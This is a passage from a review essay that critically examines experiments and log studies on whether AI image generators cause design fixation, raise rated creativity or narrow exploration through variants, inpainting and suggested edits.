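The example robot makes the experiment hard to interpret. All three groups saw it, so the researchers could measure what each tool added after people had seen a robot, but not how often people would have included the same features without seeing one. Jansson and Smith had a control group that never saw their example, and they built in faults that nobody had reason to copy. Eyes, arms and legs are reasonable features for a character, so participants might have included them anyway.

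This leaves another explanation for the main result. Google and Midjourney both tend to return typical robots, with faces and limbs, when someone types "chatbot". People who saw these pictures may have drawn more faces and limbs whether or not they had seen the example robot. Their work would still have become more like the pictures, but the tool would not have made them more attached to the example. To test this, researchers would need groups with and without the example, each divided into people with and without an image generator.

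The number of sketches could also affect the fixation scores. If participants drew the obvious idea first and moved away from it later, the group that drew the most would have more later, less robot-like sketches, which would lower its average score. The statistical model for fixation accounted for differences between people and between sketches, but not for the order in which each person drew.

The feature list also leaves out drawing style, emotional expression and cultural references, as Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues acknowledge. It records only parts such as arms and ears, so a sketch that copied the robot's mood and line work on a different body would score low.

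Most participants were novices at a new kind of software. They watched a short tutorial and then wrote very short prompts, which the researchers describe as somewhat naive use. In May 2023, waiting for Midjourney to generate images took time away from drawing. Faster generation would shorten the wait, but people using Google Images had no such wait and drew even less. Choosing among pictures also takes time, and a faster generator gives users more to choose from.

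Twenty minutes is also much shorter than most design work, and participants had no time to set the pictures aside and return to the problem later. All the evidence comes from one task, where both the obvious answer and the example were robots. A brief without such an obvious answer might give a different result. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that novices with 20 minutes to find ideas drew less and included more features of a familiar robot when they spent some of that time looking at pictures, whether the pictures came from a search engine or from Midjourney.

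### Experiments since 2025

Several researchers have since set similar tasks. The following experiments relate to parts of the Melbourne result, but none repeated its test of fixation by showing participants a sample solution and counting its features in their designs.

*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026) used the groups closest to the three in the chatbot avatar experiment but got a contrary result on originality. Its 45 industrial design students designed toys with no tool, with the image collection Pinterest or with Midjourney, and experts rated the Midjourney group's designs the most original. Yet the students in that group seldom revised their prompts and relied heavily on single pictures. Each student had 160 minutes and submitted one design, so the study couldn't measure variety. The experts' originality ratings also didn't measure how rare a design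 was.

Ge and Hou (2025), in *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, used a measure that can detect displacement. They asked 84 design students to suggest how an exhibition abroad could convey a vast terracotta army with only one warrior and one horse. Half worked with ChatGPT-4o, starting from text, while the other half gave Midjourney an existing image to work from. Eight experts then scored, from 1 to 7, how much each student's ideas repeated the pictures that student had generated.

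The ChatGPT group scored higher on repetition (3.84 against 3.00), but also on originality (3.69 against 2.81) and range of ideas (3.85 against 2.70). Students copying pictures that the judges hadn't seen before could produce this pattern, which resembles the goddess case. But the two groups used different products as well as different kinds of input, so the gap may have little to do with text prompts. All 84 students used AI, so the experiment can't show whether either group repeated or explored more than students working without it.

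*Sketching with generative AI* (Liu, Kay and colleagues, 2025) tested the step from picture to sketch more directly. In sessions between late 2024 and January 2025, participants drew "time", "infinity" and "trust" and wrote a caption for each drawing. Software used the caption to produce either a written suggestion from GPT-4 or a line drawing from DALL-E, and the participant drew the same theme again with the suggestion in view. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that written suggestions would free people from familiar symbols better than drawings would.

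Among the 76 participants, creativity scores rose after written suggestions but not after pictures. Their second drawings also differed more from their first, measured by embedding distance, after written suggestions than after pictures. These results fit the idea that pictures anchor people. But DALL-E worked from each person's own caption, so its picture may have repeated the person's first idea. Liu and colleagues also included no group that drew again without AI, so they can't tell whether pictures held people back or merely failed to help.

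The scoring may also have rewarded participants for borrowing GPT-4's phrasing, because GPT-4 wrote the suggestions and then scored the drawings from their captions. A participant could therefore earn a higher score without drawing anything more inventive. Human raters saw the drawings too, and their scores correlated well with GPT-4's (0.73 after the suggestions), so borrowed wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

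In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), the lead researcher of the avatar experiment again studied 20-minute character design, this time with nine students and no planted example. Each student designed three app mascots, generating pictures from text, a sketch, or a sketch with short written tags. Every condition involved AI, and the model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is even older than Midjourney V4.

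The nine students produced 55 designs with text input, 68 with sketch input and 54 with sketches and tags. The sample was too small to establish whether sketching increased fluency, and the results for variety were also inconclusive. Adding tags lowered originality by an estimated 0.06, with an interval from −0.12 to just below zero. Borrowing from the brief also recurred. One student, designing a mascot for a hiking app, described building the prompt around keywords such as "eco-friendly" and "hiking".

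## Experiments in which image generators raised creativity

The avatar experiment linked Midjourney with more fixation, but no judge rated the designs. In most experiments that did use judges, design professionals, clients or online volunteers rated work made with an image generator as more novel, original or creative than work made without one. Their ratings of usefulness were much less consistent.

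### Posters in two stages

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, split a design task into two stages. Participants first thought up and sketched ideas, then turned a favourite into a finished design. One group had an image generator only for the idea stage, another only for the execution stage, a third for both and a fourth for neither.

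In the first experiment, 192 students designed a poster promoting a rural county in southeast China. The 84 design majors counted as experts, and the other 108, from subjects such as marketing, counted as novices. The tool was Stable Diffusion V1.1, an early model from 2022. In the second, 120 working designers used Midjourney V6.1, from 2024, to advertise a farm product from a low-income area in a real competition. In both experiments, three design professionals rated every submission from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance and complexity.

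The table compares groups that had AI at only one stage with the group that never had it. For the execution stage, novelty means the improvement since the idea stage. "Unclear" marks differences that the researchers could not statistically distinguish from zero.

| Group and stage with AI | Novelty | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| All students, ideas | +1.32 | +7.6 |
| Professionals, ideas | +2.71 | +12.0 |
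| Novice students, execution | +0.62 | +1.0 (unclear) |
| Design students, execution | +0.24 (unclear) | +13.2 |
| Professionals, execution | +0.60 (unclear) | +14.6 |

AI raised ratings at the idea stage, and design students gained about as much as novices. Across the two student groups that had AI at this stage, novelty rose by 76%, relevance by 24% and complexity by 97%. These percentages look large partly because the scores were so low. The average novelty rating at this stage was 1.74 out of 7, and the 76% increase amounts to about one point.

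Hou, Wang and colleagues expected AI to speed up this stage, but it slowed people down. They call the students' extra six minutes slight, yet their averages imply that students without AI spent only about six and a half minutes on ideas, so AI nearly doubled the time. Some of the gain may come from working longer, and some probably comes from looking more finished, since a generated picture looks more complete than a quick sketch. Among the professionals who had AI for ideas only, the lead in novelty shrank from 2.7 points to a still large 1.6 once everyone had produced a finished design.

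At the execution stage, novices improved on all three ratings and took little extra time. Design students took 57% (12 to 13 minutes) longer, without a clear improvement on any rating. The professionals showed the same pattern.

The professionals showed no clear improvement in novelty at this stage, but AI may still have helped them. Their estimated gain (0.60) was almost the same as the novice students' (0.62), but their ratings varied more, so the estimate was less certain. Among the students, the difference in novelty gain between novices and design majors was also well within the range of chance. Only the differences in complexity and time were statistically clear. The evidence that AI slows trained designers at this stage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't make their work more novel.

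### Expertise fixation

Hou, Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to expertise fixation, also called the Einstellung effect, which is the habit of sticking to a practised method when a better one exists. The psychologist Abraham Luchins described the effect in 1942. Later researchers gave expert chess players positions they could win with either a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Most chose the famous sequence and missed the shorter one, though they believed they were looking for something better.

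This differs from fixation on an example, because the idea blocking the alternatives comes from the expert's own training. A poster designer might always sketch by hand, then add colour, refine the lines and set the text. An image generator returns all of this at once, so the designer has to take the picture apart or redo it to continue in the usual way.

To test this explanation, the researchers counted revisions in screen recordings. Professionals who had AI only for the execution stage averaged 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 for those without AI. Design students in the same conditions averaged 17.5 and 12.2, but with about 20 students in each group, the difference was not statistically clear. The professionals also reported that using AI to execute a design differed from their usual routine, while using it for ideas did not.

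Revision counts are ambiguous evidence of fixation, because a designer may revise to fix a badly drawn hand or because they can't let go of a habit. The chess players missed a solution known to be better, but here nobody showed that the AI's way of working was better for trained designers, so keeping to their own method may have been good judgment.

Design students who had AI at both stages spent about 2.5 minutes longer on execution than those without AI, and professionals about 6.5 minutes longer, but neither difference was clear. The slowdown was clear only among professionals who received the tool after sketching an idea without it. They may have lost time trying to get a text-to-image model to reproduce what they had pictured. Students who received the tool at the same point didn't slow down, perhaps because they had a less definite picture in mind or accepted a looser match.

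InnovationMap's news article *Houston researcher examines how AI helps and hurts creativity* reports that expert designers who used AI took 57% longer. It omits that the figure covers only participants who first received AI at the execution stage, and these participants were design students. In the same article, Hou says that for designers "it can become burdensome to revise what AI made".

### Toys for older adults

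In the toy experiment by Xia and colleagues, students designed wooden toys to exercise older people's minds. Fifteen worked without a tool, 15 with Pinterest and 15 with Midjourney. Each student drew the final concept by hand, in marker on a large sheet, with notes on how the toy worked. Ten experts scored each sheet out of five on four criteria, without knowing which group it came from.

The Midjourney and Pinterest groups both designed toys that scored higher on effectiveness and originality than those of the group without a tool. The Midjourney concepts scored highest on originality but lowest on usability and feasibility, where the Pinterest concepts scored highest. The experts found the Midjourney concepts imaginative but often hard to make or poorly suited to older users.

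Judging by the students' logs, the original toys probably did not come from a wide search. Pinterest users kept refining their keywords and drew analogies from many images, for example basing a toy on tying knots, though some came close to copying. Midjourney users seldom revised their prompts and relied on single pictures. This would fit Xia and colleagues' suggestion that Midjourney's polished pictures encouraged students to settle early on particular visual details.

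None of these differences has adequate statistical support. Xia and colleagues say they used Friedman tests, which check whether judges rank several conditions consistently, but they report no test result for any criterion and show the scores only in a chart. Even a clear result might show only that these ten experts agreed about these 45 toys, not that toys by another 15 students with Midjourney would score similarly. They also describe the difference in prompt revisions without giving counts.

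Xia and colleagues propose combining the tools in a cycle of divergence, search, generation and validation. A student designing a toy might start with their own ideas, look up existing toys and the needs of older users, generate unfamiliar forms, and then check whether people could make and use the result. The cycle addresses each tool's weaknesses, but the experiment did not test it, because every student used one tool or none. Some teachers have since built courses around a fixed order of tools.

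### Advertisements for a research group

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues had 36 people, mostly design students or recent graduates, work both with and without AI, so differences in talent between groups could not affect the comparison. An earlier version, *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024), called the participants designers, but the later one describes them as novices.

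In each of two sessions, participants had 25 minutes to make one or two social media advertisements for a university research group. In one session they used ChatGPT with the image generator DALL-E 3, plus other software for corrections. In the other they used programs such as Photoshop or Canva and could search for stock images. Half the participants started with AI. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all 105 eligible advertisements, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each, all without being told which had involved AI.

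The table gives the estimated difference that AI made. The scales had seven points, except for the clients' usefulness scale, which had eleven.

| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (unclear) | +0.45 |
| Useful | +0.02 (unclear) | 0.00 (unclear) |
| Suits the organisation | −0.19 (unclear) | not asked |

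Clients judged usefulness by predicting how well the advertisement would perform, and volunteers judged it by saying whether they would click on it. The estimates are precise enough to make a large improvement in usefulness unlikely. On the clients' scale, the plausible range is from about a third of a point worse to a third of a point better. Fu and colleagues didn't run the advertisements, so nobody knows which would have attracted more clicks.

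Fu and colleagues use ratings of weirdness to measure unconventionality, but an advertisement can look weird because it is inventive or because it is flawed. The clients praised the AI-supported work for its bright colours and eye-catching compositions, but complained of clutter, illegible text and an uncanny face. A more reliable image generator might therefore produce better advertisements that score lower on this measure.

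When asked to name their best advertisement, 17 of the 36 participants picked one made with AI and 19 picked one made without it.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a session with AI made people more creative afterwards. The 36 participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, and their results showed no clear difference between sessions overall. The 12 who had never designed with AI listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session and 12.5 after the other session, and their answers covered more categories after the AI session. But the researchers measured several abilities and moods and divided the participants in two ways, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance.

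### Photographs and abstract paintings

Ge and Hou found a different kind of gain in their terracotta army experiment, which compared ways of using AI. They varied the tool and also gave half the students photographs of the terracotta warriors and the other half abstract paintings of geometric blocks based on those photographs.

In the first half hour, when students listed ideas, those with abstract paintings scored higher on originality (3.60 against 2.89 out of 7) and range of ideas (3.62 against 2.94). The experts also considered their ideas more practical (3.85 against 3.34). A painting of blocks can suggest more things, such as a crowd, a wall or a shadow, than a photograph of a warrior can.

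Yet the same students also repeated more from the pictures they had generated (3.72 against 3.10). The ChatGPT group had shown the same combination. A student can copy closely and still explore broadly by taking a different idea from each of several varied pictures, such as mirrors from one and lighting from another.

The students then spent 25 minutes developing one idea. Among those with photographs, ChatGPT users scored well above Midjourney users on originality (3.69 against 2.52), but the tools made no clear difference for students with abstract paintings.

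Parts of Ge and Hou's paper conflict. One line gives the abstract group the lower originality score in this second task, 3.10 against 3.74, although the surrounding text reports an advantage for that group. The labels are evidently reversed, because the two photograph groups' scores, 3.69 and 2.52, average 3.10. It is harder to tell which advice Ge and Hou intended for developing an idea, because they recommend text-to-image tools with realistic pictures in their discussion but with abstract pictures in their conclusion. Designers therefore can't treat either combination as established.

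### Higher ratings and a narrow search

These gains can be consistent with the fixation findings because the researchers measured different things. A student might type one prompt, receive four pictures and base a toy on the strangest. Judges could find that toy more original than anything the student would have drawn unaided, even though the student explored only one direction. Xia and colleagues describe roughly this pattern. Their students drew every concept by hand, so the polish of generated pictures can't directly explain the higher originality ratings, though it might in the poster and advertising experiments.

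Most of the ratings are also of single works. A judge seeing a glowing robot for the first time may call it creative, even if a hundred other designers have made similar ones. Fu and colleagues noticed recurring bright colours and complex compositions and suggest that an "AI style" may be emerging, but they didn't measure how alike the advertisements were. Hou, Wang and colleagues didn't measure similarity either, although nearly 200 posters for the same county would suit such a comparison well.

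*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that this narrowing depends on the stage at which people use AI, and that most of the evidence concerns text. In the poster experiments, AI raised novelty most when it helped supply the idea. If many designers use the same model, its help at that stage may also do the most to make their work alike, but this is a guess until someone compares the posters.

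*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared laypeople with professional artists and measured both kinds of diversity in one image experiment. The researchers calculated how close each image was to the average of its group and how much each participant's four images differed from one another.

The comparison group also matters, because novices working unaided may start from a narrow range of ideas, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In Xia and colleagues' study, most toys that students designed without a tool resembled common commercial ones. In Fu and colleagues' study, one client complained that the advertisements made without AI overused stock pictures of white human hands and robot hands. An image generator can seem original beside such work even if its own pictures are fairly typical.

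*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) shows that the result can depend on which group of people AI is compared with. Raters scored pictures on originality, vividness, appeal and similar qualities, which the researchers combined into one creativity score. AI pictures based on human ideas scored about the same as pictures by people who weren't artists, and the gap of 0.09 could be due to chance. They scored 0.51 below pictures by visual artists.

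### Disagreements that remain

Working designers also gained at the idea stage, so a weak comparison group can't explain all of the gains. They were still ahead on novelty in the finished designs, where a difference in polish matters less. Other teams would need to repeat the result to show how general it is.

The experiments also had mixed results on whether AI makes people try more ideas. In the poster experiments, design students tried 2.9 ideas with AI and 1.9 without it, and professionals tried 3.7 and 1.9. In the avatar experiment, people with Midjourney drew slightly fewer sketches than people without a tool, though that difference was uncertain. The instructions may partly explain why the results differ. The avatar participants had to produce as many sketches as possible and averaged more than five unaided, whereas the poster designers stopped at about two. Quick alternatives from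 a tool may help people who would otherwise stop early, but take drawing time from people already trying to produce many. Nobody has tested this by giving both instructions in one experiment.

These counts also don't measure how different the ideas were, since three posters of the same mountain at different times of day could count as three ideas. Hou, Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI reduced fixation at the idea stage. The students in the first experiment had seen example poster ideas, so the researchers could have counted features copied from those examples, as the avatar researchers did with their robot. Without that count, the higher ratings show that the early designs were better, but not that the students were less fixated.

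The results on usefulness are the hardest to reconcile. When the professionals used AI at the idea stage, their finished designs scored about one point higher for relevance to the brief. With AI, the advertisements in Fu and colleagues' study were no more useful, and the toys in Xia and colleagues' study were less feasible. The criteria differ, since a poster can suit its theme without persuading anyone, and a toy also has to be built. But two of the three tasks were advertising, so the type of product doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The professionals may have rejected striking pictures that didn't fit the brief, while the novices, who had 25 minutes, may have submitted them.

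## Variants, inpainting and suggested edits

Few people stop at the first picture an image generator produces. Many ask for a variant, regenerate part of the picture or accept an edit the software suggests. Each takes less effort than thinking of a new idea, so designers may stay with one they would otherwise have dropped. The largest study of this possibility compares user logs from two platforms in 2022 and 2023, when image generators were new to most people.

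### Two platforms compared

Torricelli, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI*, analysed more than 145,000 prompts from two platforms. One set came from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service, in August 2022, where users typed a prompt and a bot replied with pictures. The other came from Pick-a-Pic, a website launched in January 2023, which showed two pictures for each prompt and asked the user to choose between them. A click replaced the rejected picture with a new variant, so users could keep going as long as they liked without typing anything more.

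Pick-a-Pic had 992 users that month and the Discord server had 10,177. To compare people who were about equally active, Torricelli and colleagues paired each Pick-a-Pic user with a random Discord user whose number of submissions was within 50% of theirs. They drew the Discord sample ten times and averaged the results.

They measured exploration by how often each person changed topic. The similarity of two prompts was the number of words they shared divided by the number of different words they contained together. Two prompts in a row belonged to the same topic if their similarity was above the average for that person's prompts. The formula is:

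probability of a topic change = (runs of similar prompts − 1) ÷ (submissions − 1).

Suppose someone types these five prompts:

1. red fox in snow
2. red fox in forest
3. old lighthouse at night
4. old lighthouse at dawn
5. city tram

The two fox prompts share three of the five different words they use between them, which gives a similarity of 0.6, and so do the two lighthouse prompts. All other pairs score 0. The sequence therefore has three runs, with two topic changes out of a possible four, so the probability of a topic change is 0.5.

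Discord users submitted an average of 58.0 different prompts, compared with 8.7 on Pick-a-Pic. On Discord, 63% of users changed topic at least half the time, and 16% did so at every prompt. Nearly all Pick-a-Pic users changed topic less than once in five submissions, and 26% never did. A Pick-a-Pic user needed roughly four to eight steps to move as far from a prompt as a Discord user moved in one. Torricelli and colleagues conclude that features that draw attention away from editing prompts significantly hinder exploration, though they acknowledge they couldn't control for other differences between the users.

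### Clicks counted as prompts

Much of the gap may come from how Pick-a-Pic records clicks. Each time a user rates a pair of pictures, the log shows another submission of the same prompt. Suppose the person in the example types the same five prompts on Pick-a-Pic and rates four pairs after each one. The log now contains 25 submissions but still only two topic changes, so the probability of a topic change falls from 0.5 to 2/24, or about 0.08, even though the person has had the same ideas and seen more pictures of each.

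The averages suggest that this happened on a large scale. Pick-a-Pic users made about 79 submissions each but typed only 8.7 different prompts, or about nine submissions per prompt. Discord users made about 71 submissions, most of them different. If people click eight times between prompts, the clicking alone would produce a lag of roughly four to eight steps.

Matching users by number of submissions doesn't solve this problem, because it can pair someone who typed nine prompts and clicked 70 times with someone who typed dozens of prompts. Clicking also takes much less time than writing a prompt. Counting topic changes per newly typed prompt, or per hour, would be fairer, and researchers could still do this because both datasets are public.

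The average of 58.0 also doesn't describe a typical Discord user well, because the median user in the matched samples made 11 submissions and a few very active people made thousands. Torricelli and colleagues call the two groups' activity comparable, but the test they report gives a p-value of 0.0, which would normally mean the distributions differ.

People also used the platforms for different purposes. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built the Pick-a-Pic website to collect ratings, which they used to train a model that predicts human preferences. Someone who rated ten pairs for one prompt was using the site as intended. Nobody assigned users to a platform at random, and the platforms ran different models. Torricelli and colleagues found that repeating a prompt gave more varied pictures on Pick-a-Pic than on Discord, so Pick-a-Pic users had less reason to reword their prompts.

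Variants were also available on Discord. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Discord data, describes a bot that let users choose the number of images and could return a grid of nine. The comparison is therefore between two ways of getting variants, one of which required a click for each new picture.

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) suggests that people may repeat a prompt to explore what else the model's randomness produces. It also counts replacing "dog" with "cat" as exploration. In a long prompt, that replacement would barely change the share of words the two versions have in common, so Torricelli and colleagues' method would not count it as a change of topic.

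The clicks can't easily explain why prompts were shorter on Pick-a-Pic and stayed about the same length, while Discord users wrote longer prompts as they went on. A shortcut may well lead people to put less work into their prompts, but longer prompts don't necessarily contain more developed ideas. Wang and colleagues found that Discord prompts often included stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski.

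The logs therefore show that people type less when they can click a button for another picture, but they don't show that the button narrowed people's ideas. A platform could test that by giving the button to a random half of its users and comparing how many different ideas each group tried in the same amount of time.

### Anchoring on a finished picture

Observing people at work can reveal things that logs don't record, for example what a user wanted before seeing any pictures. For *reComposer*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) watched eight professionals from the researchers' organisation use a chat-based image generator for a task from the participants' work. The participants also used the researchers' tool, which prompts users about design decisions before it generates the final image.

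A marketing manager said at the start that the picture should have a clay style to match the company's existing graphics, but forgot to include this in the prompt, and the chat tool produced an animated style. The manager worked on the picture for the whole session without correcting the style and was surprised when the researchers pointed it out, which resembles unconscious adherence.

The prompt for a staff training picture didn't specify how the employee and customer should look, so the model filled in their expressions, uniforms and apparent backgrounds. The account manager working on the picture soon stopped making substantial changes and said, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created".

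Li and colleagues describe these effects as strong but didn't count how often they occurred. The marketing manager might have forgotten the clay style even when working from a blank page. Still, the finished picture showed the wrong style throughout the session, and seeing it didn't remind the manager of the original plan.

### How inpainting could narrow a search

Inpainting may anchor people more strongly than variants do, because most of the picture stays fixed. This is an inference from how the tools work, and few researchers have tested it.

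Suppose a designer generates a poster for a café and gets a view of a street corner at dusk. She masks and regenerates the sign, then the awning, then the waiter. Each new patch keeps the same viewpoint, evening light and painted style. Once she accepts a striped awning, the tables have to match it too. Each patch she accepts limits the next one, and changing the composition would mean discarding the patches she has chosen.

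The tool also gives her finished fills to choose from. Benharrak and Pavel (2026) report in *HistoryPalette* that Photoshop's Generative Fill offers three at a time. With three fills for each of ten masks, the designer could make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different posters, but all would show the same corner at dusk. A fresh prompt might have led her to an empty cup or a map of the neighbourhood. She also needs only to pick the best of three fills, which is easier than deciding what belongs in the masked area.

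Inpainting can widen a search if the designer keeps a small part of the image and regenerates the rest. In a picture of a waiter, for example, she could keep only the waiter and try a kitchen, a beach or a plain background. Users quoted in *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on a system for producing varied images, wanted this kind of control. One complained, "I could only keep the entire image or nothing at all". The effect on exploration probably depends on how much of the picture people regenerate.

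*T-DIG* also reports that flaws build up when people edit an image repeatedly, and recommends generating a new picture from a rewritten prompt after several edits. This is meant to protect image quality, but a new picture would also free the designer from the old composition.

In much everyday work, people want a narrow result. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024) describes people using the tool for touch-ups and to extend pictures, for example to fit a horizontal photograph onto a vertical poster. The new area has to match the old one, and some users leave the prompt blank. A narrow result is riskier when someone uses the same tool before deciding what the poster should show.

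### Bicycle designs with whole-image and local editing

Chong, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting for products*, come closest to measuring how local editing affects exploration. They gave 15 people 30 minutes to design bicycles that were feasible, novel and attractive. Participants used Stable Diffusion 1.5, already an old model, on the Leonardo.AI platform. One mode generated whole pictures from prompts, and the other let people mask, erase and regenerate parts of a picture. Nine participants had never used an image generator before.

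All 15 participants started with whole images. After an average of four prompts, 14 of them picked one image and began editing parts of it. Once they had started, none went back to whole-image editing except to begin a new design.

| | Whole-image editing | Local editing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| Average words per prompt | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| Prompts asking for something novel | 73.8% | 19.8% |
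| Prompts concerned with feasibility | 78.5% | 59.4% |

This pattern is what we would expect if inpainting narrows a search, but it has other explanations. Someone who has masked a wheel will naturally ask for a wheel. Designers also ordinarily settle the overall design before the details, and participants had little time to start again in a 30-minute session. Chong and colleagues add that returning to whole-image editing took several steps on Leonardo.AI. Because everyone had access to local editing, the experiment can't show whether people without it would have tried more than four whole pictures. Whole-image editing doesn't guarantee exploration either, since people can type one similar prompt after another.

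Ten online raters scored the 18 finished bicycles for novelty, feasibility and looks. The scores showed no clear relation to how participants divided their time or prompts between the modes. This is only weak evidence that the division doesn't matter, because with 15 participants a correlation would have to be about 0.5 or larger to be statistically significant.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving all participants the same first picture and randomly assigning them to regenerate either the whole picture or only masked parts. They could then compare how many different compositions each group tried.

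### Suggested editing controls

Editing software can also suggest what to change. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor called Atelier that turns a request into sliders. If a user types "make the leaves pop", a language model that can interpret images examines the photograph and might suggest one slider for leaf contrast and another for crisp detail. Moving the leaf contrast slider from 100 to 128 changes several ordinary settings together, for example raising contrast from 20 to 49 and lowering blacks from −12 to −44. The user can adjust each setting separately or dismiss the suggestion.

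Twelve people with intermediate or professional editing experience each edited two photographs, one with the suggested controls and one without. Both versions of the editor included generative fill, so the experiment tests the suggested controls, not inpainting. For each photograph, participants had to correct a defect, brighten or restore the subject without changing the background, and then create a final look of their own.

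| Measure | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration score (0 to 20) | 16.6 | 13.8 |
| Enjoyment score (0 to 20) | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| Settings changed by hand, per minute | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Participants who felt more in control | 3 | 6 |

The other three participants felt equally in control of both versions. Eleven of the 12 preferred working with suggestions, though on average they used only 35% of them unchanged. One participant learned that adding orange to water can make it look a more natural blue, and doubted they would have found this alone.

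Some of the same people noticed that the suggestions were influencing them. One said they were more likely to accept a suggestion that fitted the project, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Another felt a little more creative but became absorbed in the options and said, "I used my brain a little less". A third said that even a brief glimpse of the AI's version primed them, and wanted to be able to turn the suggestions off.

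The exploration score comes from a questionnaire, so it measures how much people felt they explored, which can differ from what others see in the work. In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Kulkarni, Druga and colleagues (2022) had 14 non-professionals design in pairs, once with image search alone and once with an added image generator that returned eight pictures per prompt. Participants considered their work more creative with the generator, but two professional designers who didn't know which tools the pairs had used found no significant difference.

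The statistical evidence from Atelier is also modest. Amin and colleagues tested five parts of the creativity questionnaire, and neither exploration (p = 0.024) nor enjoyment (p = 0.049) would pass a strict correction for five tests. The number of settings changed doesn't measure exploration, because someone can move one slider many times while pursuing a single look.

The experiment could still provide evidence on homogenisation. Six people edited each photograph with suggestions and six without, and all of them developed a look of their own at the end. Amin and colleagues studied how people used the editor and didn't compare these final images. If the six made with suggestions were more alike than the six made without, that would suggest the proposed settings led people towards the same look, though six images per group would be a small sample.

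Tools can also offer suggestions as menus. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a poster-making tool that turns a request for changes into named settings, each with several options. In one example, one setting was a cow's role, with options such as friendly mascot or playful coach. When 24 people used both this tool and ChatGPT, they wrote 1.56 requests for changes per idea with the menus and 2.94 with ChatGPT. They also explored more ideas with the new tool (2.88 against 2.04), but it also offered a set of starting ideas, so the menus may not be the reason.

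Participants changed at least one default option in 74.8% of their refinements, which shows that they often considered alternatives. But a refinement could involve several menus, and changing just one counted. The software also wrote the alternatives, although users could edit them. One participant asked for Mexican-style art, saw an Aztec style among the options and chose it. That was a new direction for the participant, but if many users make similar requests and see the same option, their posters could become more alike.

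### Keeping discarded fills

Benharrak and Pavel's tool HistoryPalette makes it easier to reverse earlier inpainting choices. The user marks a region, types a prompt and receives four fills. When the user picks one, the software saves all four, along with their prompt and position. In Photoshop, by contrast, designers often merge a picture's layers to improve the next result, and lose the unused fills.

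Clicking on a spot in the picture brings up every fill the user has generated there. A second panel groups fills by subject, such as houses or flowers, and a third lists them by time. Hovering over an old fill shows how it would look in the current picture, and clicking pastes it in. A timeline keeps earlier versions of the whole picture.

Benharrak and Pavel tested the tool with three professional designers, who spent about an hour creating a home in a landscape, starting from a nearly empty background. Eight people playing clients then had about half an hour to revise projects that one of the researchers had prepared, with all the discarded fills available.

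On average, old fills made up 38.8% of the professionals' additions and 75.6% of the clients'. The share for individual professionals ranged from about a fifth to about three-fifths. Each participant previewed old material between 179 and 781 times, far more often than they used it. Participants used the panels organised by position and subject more than the one organised by time.

One designer generated a path to a house, then spent ten minutes adding a tree, flowers and other details. The designer then realised that an earlier version of the path looked better with these additions, and brought it back. Another designer called this "object dependency", meaning that each new object changes how well the others fit. Early choices limit later ones in ordinary inpainting, but HistoryPalette lets designers go back and change them after seeing what they added later.

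This freedom mostly applied to parts of the picture. The 11 participants pasted in old fills more than 160 times but restored an earlier version of the whole picture only ten times. The bicycle designers also seldom returned to the whole image once they began editing parts. But six of the eight clients changed the background, so working in parts didn't always preserve the original scene.

The evaluation doesn't show that HistoryPalette widens exploration, because nobody did the task with the same tool minus its saved fills, and the study didn't measure the variety or quality of the pictures. The clients started with a full palette, which made reuse the obvious choice. Speed may also have encouraged reuse, since generating a new set of fills took the professionals about 30 seconds, but Benharrak and Pavel think people mainly liked knowing exactly what they would get.

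Saved fills also come from prompts someone has already typed, so they can't supply a subject that nobody has tried. The clients usually generated something new when they wanted an addition the designer hadn't explored, such as a horse. Benharrak and Pavel warn that if reuse becomes much easier than generation, people may gradually become fixated on a fixed set of alternatives.

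## Artists on a sharing platform before and after adopting image generators

An art-sharing platform keeps what people publish month after month, so researchers can compare the same artists before and after they adopted an image generator. Most experiments last only minutes or hours, and tool logs mainly record pictures that people never publish. In 2024, Zhou and Lee published the first large comparison of artists before and after adoption, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*. They analysed over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users of a major platform and identified about 5,800 of these users as adopters.

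### Identifying adopters and measuring novelty

The platform encourages users to tag work made with AI. Zhou and Lee treated everything from before January 2021, when the first DALL-E appeared, as made without it. They classified later works as AI-made if the titles or tags included terms such as "Midjourney" or "Stable Diffusion", or if the works were posted in groups devoted to AI art. They used the date of each artist's first AI-made work as the date of adoption.

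They then compared the change among adopters with that among other artists over the same months. For example, if adopters go from 10 works a month to 16 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of adoption is the difference between the two increases, or four works a month. This comparison removes influences that affected everyone, such as a holiday season, but it assumes that both groups would have changed alike without adoption.

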